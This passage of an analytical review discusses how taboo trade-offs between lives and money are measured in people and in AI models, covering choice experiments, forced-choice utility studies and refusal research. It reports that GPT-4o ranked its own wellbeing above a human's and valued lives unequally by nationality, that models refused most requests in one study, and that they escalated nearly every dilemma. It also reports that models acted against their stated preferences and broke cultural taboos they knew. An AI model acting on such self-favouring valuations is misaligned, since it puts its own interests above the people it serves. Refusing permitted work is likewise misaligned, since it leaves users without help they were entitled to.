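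The estimated penalty was −0.44, almost as large as the effect of an extra 20 minutes of travel a day. The evidence for it was thin, since it was significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction. Including the penalty reduced the average prediction error for schemes with a taboo trade-off from 3.65 to 2.68 percentage points. But the most taboo scheme, which cut tax and travel time while increasing injuries and deaths, got 29% support, more than either the ordinary model (21%) or the penalty model (24%) predicted.

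The size of the penalty also varied greatly between people. In one version of the analysis, Chorus and colleagues assumed the penalty was normally distributed and estimated a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. Taken literally, this implies that about a third of the commuters had a positive penalty and liked a scheme better for containing a taboo trade-off, which Chorus and colleagues call "taboo-loving". This may only be a result of assuming a symmetrical curve, but it is still a reason to be cautious about quoting the average.

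### Health insurance

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, tested the penalty on larger samples in two Dutch experiments in July 2023. In the first, 708 people each made 14 choices between two health insurance policies. In every choice, one policy had a lower monthly premium, but more patients would die because it didn't cover their treatment.

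The researchers estimated one penalty for when the deadlier policy cut premiums below their current level, and another for when it raised them by less than the alternative did. They expected the first to be larger, because people who accept a premium cut in return for deaths may find it harder to think well of themselves. The table shows the results in euros on the monthly premium.

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
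|---|---|---|
| Saving 1,000 lives | €1.98 | €0.57 |
| Avoiding a taboo trade-off that cuts premiums | – | €20.26 |
| Avoiding a taboo trade-off that limits a rise | – | €9.23 |

Adding the penalties reduced the estimated value of 1,000 lives by more than two thirds. The data were the same, so the drop came from the change in model. The ordinary model can explain a preference for the safer policy only by putting a higher weight on lives. The penalty model can attribute part of that preference to a dislike of the trade itself.

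Smeele and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two policies. Policy A lowers premiums by €5 a month and causes 5,000 more deaths. Policy B raises premiums by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. Their estimated weights are 0.0268 per 1,000 lives and 0.0467 per euro, and the larger penalty is −0.9458. Policy A gains an ordinary good at the expense of lives, so it gets the penalty:

V(A) = 0.0268 × (−5) − 0.0467 × (−5) − 0.9458 = −0.846

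V(B) = 0.0268 × 10 − 0.0467 × 15 = −0.433

The logit model converts the difference into a probability:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(B) − V(A))) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.414) ≈ 0.60

Without the penalty, V(A) rises to 0.100 and the probability of choosing B falls to about 0.37. The penalty therefore switches the clear preference from A to B.

A researcher who left the penalty out would re-estimate the weights, get the inflated value for lives, and predict about 55% rather than 37%. The two models' predictions of what people will choose are nearly the same for this pair of policies, but their explanations of the choice differ.

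The two models differ more on other choices. Under the penalty model, the average person would need a saving of about €23 a month to accept a policy that causes 5,000 more deaths than the status quo, and only €26 if it causes 10,000 more. Under the ordinary model, the figures are about €10 and €20. Even for a single extra death, the penalty model gives a price of just over €20. This resembles the quantity insensitivity in the earlier experiments, but it is only partial, because each death still adds a little to the price.

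### Three groups behind one average

Both models explain the individual choices poorly. On average, the ordinary model gives the actual choice a probability of 51.1% and the penalty model 51.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both figures are geometric averages calculated from the published model fit.

Smeele and colleagues raised the figure to 58%, a large improvement, by allowing for three groups of respondents with different weights and penalties. In the table, the penalty is for a taboo trade-off that cuts premiums. The last two columns follow from the published estimates.

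| Group | Share of sample | Value of saving 1,000 lives | Penalty in euros | Penalty in deaths | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most concerned about cost | 17% | €0.17 | €6.84 | 41,000 | 2% |
| Most concerned about deaths | 31% | €2.98 | €38.29 | 13,000 | 96% |
| In between | 52% | €0.43 | €16.91 | 39,000 | 54% |

In the worked example, the 60% chance of choosing B is an average that includes one group that would almost never choose B and another that almost always would. A language model that chose B 60% of the time would match the sample's average but resemble only the middle group.

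Smeele and colleagues describe the second group as the most averse to taboo trade-offs. Its penalty is the largest of the three when measured in euros but the smallest when measured in deaths. For this group, the taboo is as bad as 13,000 deaths, compared with 41,000 for the cost-conscious group, because the second group gives each death more weight. Neither unit is more correct than the other, so there is no single measure of the taboo's strength even when the model fits.

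People in the second group were less likely to be religious than those in the middle group, and more likely to endorse an obligation to care for vulnerable people. At least in this sample, refusing to accept a low price for lives doesn't seem to depend on religious belief.

### Organ transplants

In the second experiment, 691 people considered policies that would raise premiums to pay for restoring lower-quality donor organs for transplant. The policies differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant, and the premium. People first chose between two policies and then between their choice and the current policy. Smeele and colleagues added the second step partly because some people might be unwilling to trade at all.

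This time the average penalty was close to zero (0.017, standard error 0.048), and adding it did not significantly improve the model. It also barely changed the value of saving 100 lives, which was €2.83 a month without the penalty and €2.93 with it.

When the researchers divided the respondents into four groups, only one showed a penalty, and only at the lenient 10% significance level. This group made up about 16% of the sample, and its members tended to be older. They cared about deaths, but the estimates showed no significant effect of cost or quality of life on their choices. Converting their penalty into euros means dividing by a weight on money that may well be zero, so the result (−€8.18, with a standard error of almost €8) is meaningless. The estimates fit people who followed a strict ranking or ignored the money at least as well as they fit people who reluctantly weighed lives against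 money.

Smeele and colleagues suggest that organ transplantation may engage people's moral feelings so broadly that aversion to the taboo doesn't stand out. That is possible but hard to test, because the same theory would also have explained a large penalty. The second step doesn't settle the matter, since the researchers merged both steps into a single choice among three options. Someone who kept the current policy in protest therefore counts the same as someone who thought it was the best of the three.

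### What the penalty might really measure

In both papers, the researchers decided in advance which trades were taboo. Chorus and colleagues did not ask the commuters whether they regarded road deaths as sacred or travel time as ordinary, though they agree that this would have been useful to know. Several people expressed moral discomfort when Smeele and colleagues tested their questionnaire, but the penalty in the final model applies to pairs that the researchers chose. A respondent who sees nothing wrong with a trade therefore gets the same indicator as one who is appalled by it.

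A further weakness of the insurance experiment is that every choice contained a taboo option, so the researchers couldn't compare choices with and without one. The penalty then works much like a constant bonus for the policy with fewer deaths. Moral discomfort could produce such a bonus, but so could a habit of looking at the deaths first and picking the lower number. The road experiment doesn't have this problem, since seven of its 16 schemes contained no taboo trade-off, but its evidence for a penalty was much weaker.

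Loss aversion is another possible explanation. People generally mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing, which would also make them demand more money to give up a life than they would pay to save one. Chorus and colleagues note that their design could not test this. An experiment could separate loss aversion from a taboo penalty by including routine trade-offs involving comfort and travel time, which only loss aversion should affect.

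Smeele and colleagues also set a group's penalty to zero whenever it was significantly positive. They argue that a positive penalty contradicts the idea of taboo aversion and may reflect careless answers or people who saw no moral issue. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe those who do feel aversion, but it means that no group's result can count against the hypothesis, because every group must show either aversion or no effect. The rule is presumably why the cost-conscious group has no penalty for trades that limit a premium rise.

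*Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018), a study of travel choices, shows how such a restriction can mislead. Some people seemed to ignore waiting time when the model did not allow for anyone liking to wait. Without that restriction, the model estimated that 23% of the sample valued saving waiting time at −$2 an hour, as if they would pay to wait longer. That is hard to believe, so researchers can at least see that something is wrong, whereas they could easily take a zero for a real finding.

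Smeele and colleagues also acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical, that they did not preregister their analysis plan, and that they did not test whether the penalty improves predictions of new choices. The last limitation matters most to an evaluator who wants to use the penalty as a reference judgement.

### Whose penalty is it?

The penalty has already attracted interest as a guide for machines. Chorus, Mouter and colleagues (2019), in slides also titled *Taboo trade-off aversion*, list a "human-inspired moral compass for AI" among the research team's aims. But the penalty measures how much people dislike choosing the taboo option themselves. In their earlier paper, Chorus and colleagues suggest that it probably counts for less when a government imposes a taboo policy without consulting anyone, because citizens who had no say didn't make the trade-off themselves. The same doubt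 applies when an AI system makes the decision. Some people might feel relieved that they didn't have to choose, while others might be outraged that a machine did the weighing. We can't tell which reaction is more common from a survey of people making the choice themselves.

### People who never finish the survey

A penalty can only describe people who answer. Of the 3,521 people who opened the insurance survey, 774 completed it, and of the 3,411 who opened the organ survey, 770 did. Most of the others probably left for ordinary reasons, but Smeele and colleagues report a single total for people who dropped out, did not qualify or arrived after the quota for their age or sex was full, so we can't tell how many left because they objected to the questions.

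Other research suggests that some do. In *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021), a large share of participants refused to put a price on their personal data when given the option to decline. The paper also describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which 4% of participants declined to take part fully, even though they had already travelled to the lab and would have earned money by continuing. If people will drop out over a question about their data, some will presumably drop out when asked to accept 5,000 deaths in exchange for €5 a month. Their absence would make the estimated penalty too small, as happens when researchers exclude protest responses.

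One alternative is to stop recording every answer as a choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks the options separately. If strong priorities favour different options, as when choosing between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers, the person is in conflict. If no priority favours either option, as when choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, the person is indifferent. A forced choice records both states as a preference. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want, even if they don't say whether they are conflicted or indifferent.

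This would suit the reluctant trader, who feels torn between lives and money, but it doesn't obviously suit someone who rejects the question. She cares about the deaths but may feel no conflict, because she doesn't accept that a lower premium is a reason to let anyone die. A survey that offered only "A", "B" and "I can't decide" would still misrepresent her view, since she has decided that nobody should make this trade.

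## What have tests of AI models shown about such trade-offs?

Many tests show an AI model two outcomes and accept only one of two letters as the answer, without even an "I can't decide" option. Researchers then calculate from thousands of such answers how much the model values each outcome. *Utility Engineering*, the best-known example, reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Another team soon found that GPT-4o treats lives in different countries as equal when the question allows that answer.

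### From forced choices to exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* tested 23 language models on pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive $500,000" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". One sample question set a child saved from a terminal illness against OpenAI's model weights saved from deletion, which comes close to a taboo trade-off. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

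To turn the choices into a scale, the researchers assumed that a model's valuation of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average, μ, with a spread of σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. A program searches for the averages and spreads that best fit all the choices together.

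For exchange rates, the outcomes described quantities, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country. The researchers fitted a curve to each good, where N is the quantity and a and b are constants:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Setting the curves for two goods equal shows how much of one is worth as much as a given amount of the other. If goods X and Y have the same a, the result is a constant rate:

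Units of Y per unit of X = e^((bX − bY) / a)

A rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life therefore means the two b's differ by about 2.3 times a. If the a's differ, the rate changes with the number of lives, so no single figure describes it.

Most of the published rates compare people with people, by nationality or religion, so they concern tragic trade-offs. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers didn't compare these rates with human answers. To get a human standard for retraining a model, they used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate a citizens' assembly, with member profiles drawn from US census data. Each simulated citizen voted for one of two outcomes and couldn't refuse to choose.

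### Where a refusal would go

The paper's description of the procedure doesn't explain what happened to answers other than "A" or "B". Even if every model followed the instruction, the later steps could hide the fact that a model won't weigh one good against another.

One reason is that a logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so some quantity of one good always matches any quantity of another. The fitted curves therefore cannot show that a model would never trade one for the other. If a model chose a life over money every time, its choices would set only a lower limit on the gap between the two, but the curves would still produce a price. With a equal to 1 and a gap of 20 between the b's, one life would come out at about $485 million.

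The researchers checked the fit and left a good out of the published rates if the error was too large. This makes the remaining rates more accurate, but it has the same drawback as dropping protest responses, because a good that a model won't trade smoothly may be one of the first excluded.

Models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome was listed first. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it, and counts it as a 50–50 split. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Counting such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports the interpretation.

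But a model that had no way to reject a question might also fall back on "A". If it did so when choosing between a child's life and $1 million, the procedure would record that it values the child at exactly $1 million. A small change in the offer could help distinguish indifference from an inability or refusal to compare. Someone who is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car, whereas someone who can't or won't compare them has no reason to switch. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to settle this, and the same test on a life would be more informative than one on a car.

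### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from the 11 countries that *Utility Engineering* had used for its exchange rates. They tested every pair in both directions, three times each. In one version, GPT-4o answered on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side. The other version added a fifth point in the middle, meaning "No preference".

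GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so every country scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, it ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format may have produced the apparent bias. They note that their study isn't an exact replication because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

People responded in much the same way when Bigman and Gray let them treat men and women equally. The comparison is loose, because those participants judged sex rather than nationality, and Khan and colleagues didn't give their country questions to people. Still, an evaluator who gave a neutral option only to GPT-4o, or only to people, could easily describe the side that had it as fair and the other as biased.

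The forced answers may still be meaningful despite the neutral ones. *Utility Engineering* had already pointed out that a model asked outright may deny preferring one nationality, and argued that its many separate choices reveal the preference it denies. A developer could have trained GPT-4o to give the diplomatic answer without removing the underlying tendency. Both teams found an uneven ranking under forced choice, so the tendency isn't just random. It would matter much more in a system that has to rank patients without ties than in one that can ignore nationality.

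A model that shows no preference between equal numbers of lives in two countries may value every life the same, or it may refuse to compare lives at all. Researchers could distinguish these by offering a choice between saving one life in Japan and saving ten in the United States. A model that values lives equally should save the ten, while one that refuses to compare should still show no preference.

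*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, but every version still asked for a choice between two options. GPT-4o's answers seem to be fairly stable within one format and to change when the format does. Bartels and Medin found the same when they asked people about the dam in two ways.

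### Reruns on newer models

The *Utility Engineering* team doesn't appear to have published a reply to Khan and colleagues, but other researchers have reused the team's method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied it to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and what they do. Models can therefore give coherent answers to a questionnaire and still act differently, as people do when they violate their own protected values.

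*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) questions whether a model has a single set of preferences. It found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting in which it is deployed. It also extends the test to 50 outcomes, including sums of money and deaths averted in seven regions. *Utility Engineering* had tested one change of setting, placing its questions inside software-engineering logs, and found little change. Evaluators should probably test a model in the setting where people will use it.

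*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, which allows for models that have no finite exchange rate. It estimates the weight a model gives to its own tokens, to an environmental good and to the gap between its payoff and someone else's. The three weights are scaled to add up to one, so a model that gives no weight to its own payoff still has a valid set of weights, although its exchange rates are no longer finite. Reporting the weights as well as the rates would preserve that result. The paper summarises the rates with medians instead of averages.

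Incoherence about lives and money is also hard to interpret without a comparison with ordinary goods. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models descriptions of what a person wants and asked them to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Consistent answers would have fit a single dollar value for each item, but the models' answers did not. People don't generally regard hotel rooms as sacred, so a model that gives contradictory prices for a life may just be bad at giving prices.

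### Omission bias beside human samples

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", which people didn't, so rewording a dilemma could reverse a model's advice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

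A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a tendency to answer no. A model that prefers inaction will answer no to "Would you open the dam?" and yes to "Would you keep the dam shut?", while one that tends to answer no will answer no to both. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that both models have omission bias.

A model with a stronger bias than the human average may still resemble some people. A cautious model might closely match people whose protected values forbid harmful acts, but differ greatly from people whose values demand action. To find out which people a model resembles, a researcher would have to ask the human participants about their protected values and report each group's results separately.

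### Moral Machine dilemmas with a way out

Researchers have repeatedly given language models the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. Unlike the website's visitors, a model can write that it won't answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused in initial testing, and attributes this to built-in safety mechanisms. The study compared models with aggregate human judgements on a scale from 0 ("Protect the passenger at all costs") to 100 ("Maximize the number of lives saved"). The scale has no option for objecting, so someone who rejected both aims could only choose a number near the middle, which would look like a compromise.

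A more recent test, *Act or Escalate?* (2026), let models escalate a decision, or pass it on, instead of making it. The six models escalated 68% to 100% of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, with Qwen3.5-9B escalating least often. Llama 3.3 70B escalated 97.7% of the dilemmas when the researchers supplied an extra signal and 99.9% when they didn't. The rates for most other models also changed little with the signal.

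The paper takes these high rates as a sign that the models recognise how uncertain the dilemmas are. That may be right, but a model could also escalate because it objects to ranking victims, or because its developer trained it to hand over anything that mentions death. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know the model's reasons, just as survey researchers have to ask people why they entered zero.

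There is no human escalation rate to compare with these figures. Bigman and Gray's option to treat people equally comes closest, but choosing it tells the car what to do instead of handing the decision to someone else. An evaluator could instead drop the escalated cases and compare the rest with human choices. For Llama 3.3 70B without the signal, that would leave about one dilemma in 1,000 to compare.

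The researchers excluded GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini from the results because of restrictions from content filters. This was probably unavoidable, but the range of 68% to 100% therefore leaves out the systems whose filters interfered most with the test.

### What a model's refusal can mean

A model may refuse to put a price on a child because of a much broader habit of refusing, rather than because of a protected value like those a person might hold. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families with requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason against the rule but declined anyway.

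The study used another model, GPT-5.4, to sort the responses into help, outright refusal and deflection. It covered requests for help, not trade-offs between lives and money, but it is a good reason not to count every refusal as a moral position. If a model refuses to choose between a transplant and hospital equipment, a researcher should also ask it to choose between two kinds of equipment. If it refuses both, that would suggest that the hospital setting or the request for a decision caused the refusals.

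Sorting the responses more finely also helps. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. Each request had a plain version and one that pressed harder for the unkind content. The study classified each response as full compliance, compliance with a disavowal, partial compliance, refusal with an alternative, flat refusal, or a request for clarification. The table shows the percentage of responses in the three most revealing of these six categories.

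| Model | Plain version: full compliance | Plain version: asked for clarification | Under pressure: refused and offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 4% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 5% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 60% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused the plain version at least 60% of the time if asking for clarification counts as a refusal, and at most 5% of the time if it doesn't. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the plain requests at almost the same rate, but GPT-5 refused far more often when the request pushed harder. Newer versions of several of these models have since appeared.

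The six models also served as judges, and the label for each response came from the five that hadn't written it. They agreed closely on the responses under pressure (Fleiss' kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on the plain ones (0.53). Jalal-Kamali used no human judges, arguing that people also disagree about such labels. More importantly, nobody gave the same requests to human participants, so we can't tell whether offering an alternative 91% of the time is unusually principled or what most people would do if a friend asked them to write something unkind.

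In another part of the study, the researcher told DeepSeek-R1 to keep values out of its reasoning. In 83 of its 100 reasoning traces, the model raised the concern and then set it aside, and it never objected. The labels can miss this, since the answers alone looked like full compliance. Observers who dislike Robert for considering the money might care about that difference, though these tasks were far less serious than his.

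### Rankings of values

Researchers can also test which values a model prioritizes without asking it for a price. The most direct comparisons with people involve routine trade-offs, which few people would refuse to make. In the study by Murthy and colleagues, language models chose one of eight phrases to tell someone what they thought of a cake or a poem. An earlier study had given people the same situations, so the researchers could use the same cognitive model to compare how much weight people and language models gave to honesty and kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the language models in consistent directions, but more sharply than they shifted people. The language models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, have newer successors. Neither the people nor the language models could decline to choose, which matters little when judging a cake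 but would be a serious limitation if the trade-off involved a child's life.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which people arrange statements in order of priority. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns. The top column held exactly eight statements and the middle one 28. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns.

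The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Some model families matched this structure more closely than others, and a model could score well overall but match poorly on particular kinds of values. The prompt's wording also affected the results.

A Q-sort suits people who can rank their values but won't put a price on them. But it forces someone with nine protected values to leave at least one out of the top column. The ranking also doesn't show whether a value placed first is slightly more important than the others or can't be traded for anything.

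The main measure of similarity also cannot assess a model whose values are so firm that it gives exactly the same ranking every time. Zheng and colleagues derived the human structure from differences between 35 people, but each model's structure from differences between ten repeated runs. If those runs were identical, there would be no variation to analyse and the score would be undefined. The researchers used a simpler correlation for such cases.

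Tim, who gives only his first name, published a larger ranking on the Alignment Forum. He used a data set of 43,960 questions, each of which set two of 3,302 values against each other. Models answered in their own words, and a grading model scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values. He treated each question as a contest and gave each value a strength based on which contests it won. The logit formula converts the difference between two values' strengths into the probability that one beats the other.

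For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, so the formula gives dramatic craft a 99.9% chance of beating narrative restraint. For GPT-4.1-mini, the strengths were 1.71 and −0.02, which gives about 85%. The rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of new contests for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini; guessing would get 50%. Tim did not compare the models with people, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested.

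Models could refuse requests in this data set, but their refusals may have counted as choices between values. In one example, a user wanted help recovering deleted files for an investigation into a suspected child predator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and suggested that the police use their own specialists. The grading model gave the reply 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 out of 6 for "experience sharing", so the reply presumably counted as favoring legal justice. A model with strict rules about computer forensics could therefore rise in the ranking for justice without having weighed justice against anything.

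Mahajan's *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also let models write freely. Three open-weight models (QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B) answered three dilemmas ten times each, including one between public safety and confidentiality. A program scored each answer by its moral vocabulary and its similarity to standard statements of 11 ethical outlooks, and the answers fell into rule-based, balanced and pragmatic styles. These scores describe the language a model uses to discuss a conflict, so two answers that both appeal to duty could score alike even if one favors disclosing a danger and the other favors keeping it confidential.

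### Taboos that models know but break

A protected value gives little protection if a model applies it only when asked about it directly. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested models for this problem with more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is the rule against giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models directly whether such a gift would be acceptable. They also disguised the taboo in an ordinary conversation, and a model failed if its answer overlooked or endorsed the offensive behaviour. In a third set of questions, they changed the country so that the behaviour became harmless, to catch models that objected to everything.

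In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the direct questions correctly but broke the taboo in 87.0% of the disguised ones. Qwen3-14B did best on the disguised questions when it could reason first, but still failed 67.0% of them. Newer models have replaced both.

The direct questions had only two possible answers, so guessing inflates the first figure. If Gemini guessed whenever it couldn't identify a taboo, and half of its guesses were right, it could identify about 42% of the taboos. Not recognising the rest would explain failures on at most 58% of the disguised questions, but its actual failure rate was 29 percentage points higher. The gap between knowledge and behaviour is therefore probably real, although this rough calculation assumes that both sets of questions covered equally familiar taboos.

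The study judges models against written rules. He and colleagues collected the taboos from websites, kept those with an authoritative source or at least two matching statements, and had experts check them. They didn't give the disguised questions to people from the 77 places, some of whom might also miss a taboo buried in a conversation. Giving a green hat also isn't a taboo trade-off, because the rule forbids the gift whatever anyone would gain from it. The study shows that a model's correct answer about a norm is weak evidence that the model will follow it. Evaluators should remember this when a model says that life is beyond price.

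### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies used the questions that produced the main findings about protected values in people. There seems to be no published test in which models judge Robert for hesitating over Johnny's transplant, or in which they answer Baron's questions about whether any benefit could justify an action and their answers are compared with those of human participants. The closest is the study by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, which used Hanselmann and Tanner's scenarios.

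Tetlock's and Baron's studies have been public for more than 20 years, so if researchers simply reran them on a model, it may already have been trained on both the scenarios and the results. If it condemned Robert for thinking too long, it might be repeating the published findings about people. Researchers would need new scenarios with the same structure, and new human answers for comparison.

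## Which human answer should serve as the standard?

Even with new scenarios and new participants, an evaluator would have to decide which of a person's answers to use. A woman asked whether a hospital should buy kidneys might at first refuse to discuss it. An hour later, after hearing about the safeguards, she might accept the idea. The following week she might vote for a hospital budget that implies a price for a life. The evaluator could compare a model with her refusal, her considered answer or her vote, or could instead test the model against a written rule.

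### The first refusal

Survey researchers usually treat a refusal as a missing answer. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some commitments consist partly of refusing to compare. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), Chang sets out Raz's argument in detail before rejecting it.

Raz observes that most people would refuse to give up a friend for money and would be indignant at the suggestion. He thinks that social conventions make these reactions part of friendship, so anyone who lacks them has some other kind of relationship. He argues that the refusal can express high regard for friendship only if friends believe that friendship and money can't be compared at all. If they merely thought that friendship was worth more, they should be happy to buy a new friend at a good price, and they aren't. Fiske and Tetlock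 sum up this kind of view as "to compare is to destroy".

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She holds that a comparison between two goods can be true only if it has some practical use, so where nobody has a good reason to compare their overall value, neither is better and they aren't equal. This fits her complaint that cost-benefit analysis has no place for goods that people value as "unique and irreplaceable". If either philosopher is right, a model's answer that names a price for a friendship reflects a misunderstanding of friendship, and an evaluator who excludes the human refusals discards the correct answers.

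Chang objects that someone can think her friend is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. Also, if money can't measure friendship, then friendship can't measure money either, so a belief in incomparability can't explain why people revere only one of them. Chang suggests that people who call friendship "incomparable" mean that it is incomparably better, as a critic might say of a great pianist. Against Anderson, Chang argues that almost any comparison could be useful to somebody. Even ranking a Bach concerto against a Picasso nude, which seems pointless, could help a charity decide which of two events to fund.

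These objections seem right, but they count more against the philosophers' explanation of the refusal than against the refusal itself. A friend who thinks friendship is vastly better than money will turn the money down as firmly as one who thinks the two can't be compared. Someone who ranks friendship strictly above money will say that it is better, while someone who follows Raz will deny that it is better, worse or equal. An evaluator who hears only "I won't answer that" can't tell which view the person holds, and should record the refusal without assuming either.

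Raz's argument is harder to apply to a machine. He holds that people who put money before friends are incapable of having friends, not that they are making a mistake. A language model that put a price on a friendship would therefore show only that it isn't a friend, which most people probably assume already.

Baron and Leshner also describe protected values as rules for the holder's own conduct. People with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect what the company or anyone else does. Such a personal rule doesn't settle what a machine should do. But models advise parents and friends, and a model that helps a father choose between a higher salary and time with his daughter should understand why he might resent seeing her treated as a number in a calculation. People's first refusals are probably a better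 test of whether a model recognises their commitments than of what it should choose itself.

Even for that purpose, an evaluator has to exclude responses that come from confusion. Lichtenstein and colleagues point to people who wanted a say but couldn't understand a badly worded question.

### The answer after reflection

Baron and Leshner think of values as standards that people use to judge outcomes and that they endorse after thinking about them. People construct values much as they construct concepts, and can do it well or badly. On this view, a very young child has desires but no values, and an adult who says "never" without considering any exceptions may have overgeneralised.

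Baron and Leshner give an example from McClosky and Brill's survey of American attitudes to civil liberties. In it, 89% of respondents said they believed in free speech for all, whatever a person's views, but only 29% thought that groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan should be allowed to state their views on public television. Many people may have endorsed the general statement without thinking of Nazis. Baron and Leshner point out that the two answers may not conflict, because a right to speak needn't include a right to appear on television. In their own experiments, they had people supply their own counterexamples, so nobody had to accept a researcher's idea of a contradiction.

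The case for using considered answers is that they depend less on what happened to come to mind. A government that asks the public about forests and a developer who wants a model to reflect human values presumably both want opinions that people will still hold after hearing the other side.

But a challenge can pressure people as well as prompt them to think. Baron and Leshner suggest that a kind of "cognitive therapy" could make protected values less of an obstacle to public decisions. They asked people to think of benefits that would justify an action, but didn't ask those who already accepted it to think of reasons to refuse. Someone who approves of a dam because it provides cheap power might also change her mind if asked to imagine the last fish of its species. If only the refusers have to reconsider, the sample will tend to shift towards accepting trade-offs, even if each person reflects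 honestly.

An evaluator can correct much of this by asking everyone for the best argument against their own answer, then repeating the original question a week later, when the interviewer's expectations should matter less. Some people will still change their answers out of politeness, but first answers have problems too, so this doesn't seem a good enough reason to go back to them.

Baron and Leshner also propose a way to get numbers from people who refuse to trade. Following a suggestion by the economist Thomas Schelling, they would ask about small amounts of harm and extrapolate to larger ones. Suppose a woman agrees that a town may skip a €5 safety check that would remove a one-in-a-million risk of one death. Her answer implies that preventing a death is worth at most:

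€5 / 0.000001 = €5,000,000

Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would find this extrapolation acceptable. The simplest way to find out is to show her the figure. She might accept it, or she might decide that the town should pay for the check after all. In the second case, an evaluator who had used the €5 million figure would have attributed to her a value she rejects on reflection.

### What opponents of organ markets object to

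Another way to get people to reconsider is to change the facts, which persuaded 40% of those who opposed organ markets in the study that Iliev and colleagues describe. Tetlock (2000), in *Coping With Trade-Offs*, reports what seems to be the same test, which also covered adoption markets. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a post on the blog Bet On It, 90% of those surveyed opposed such markets. They worried that the markets would exploit the poor and that the rich would get the organs and babies, and they thought there might be non-market solutions. When Tetlock stipulated vouchers for the poor, a high guaranteed minimum income for everyone and the failure of every non-market method, 60% were still opposed.

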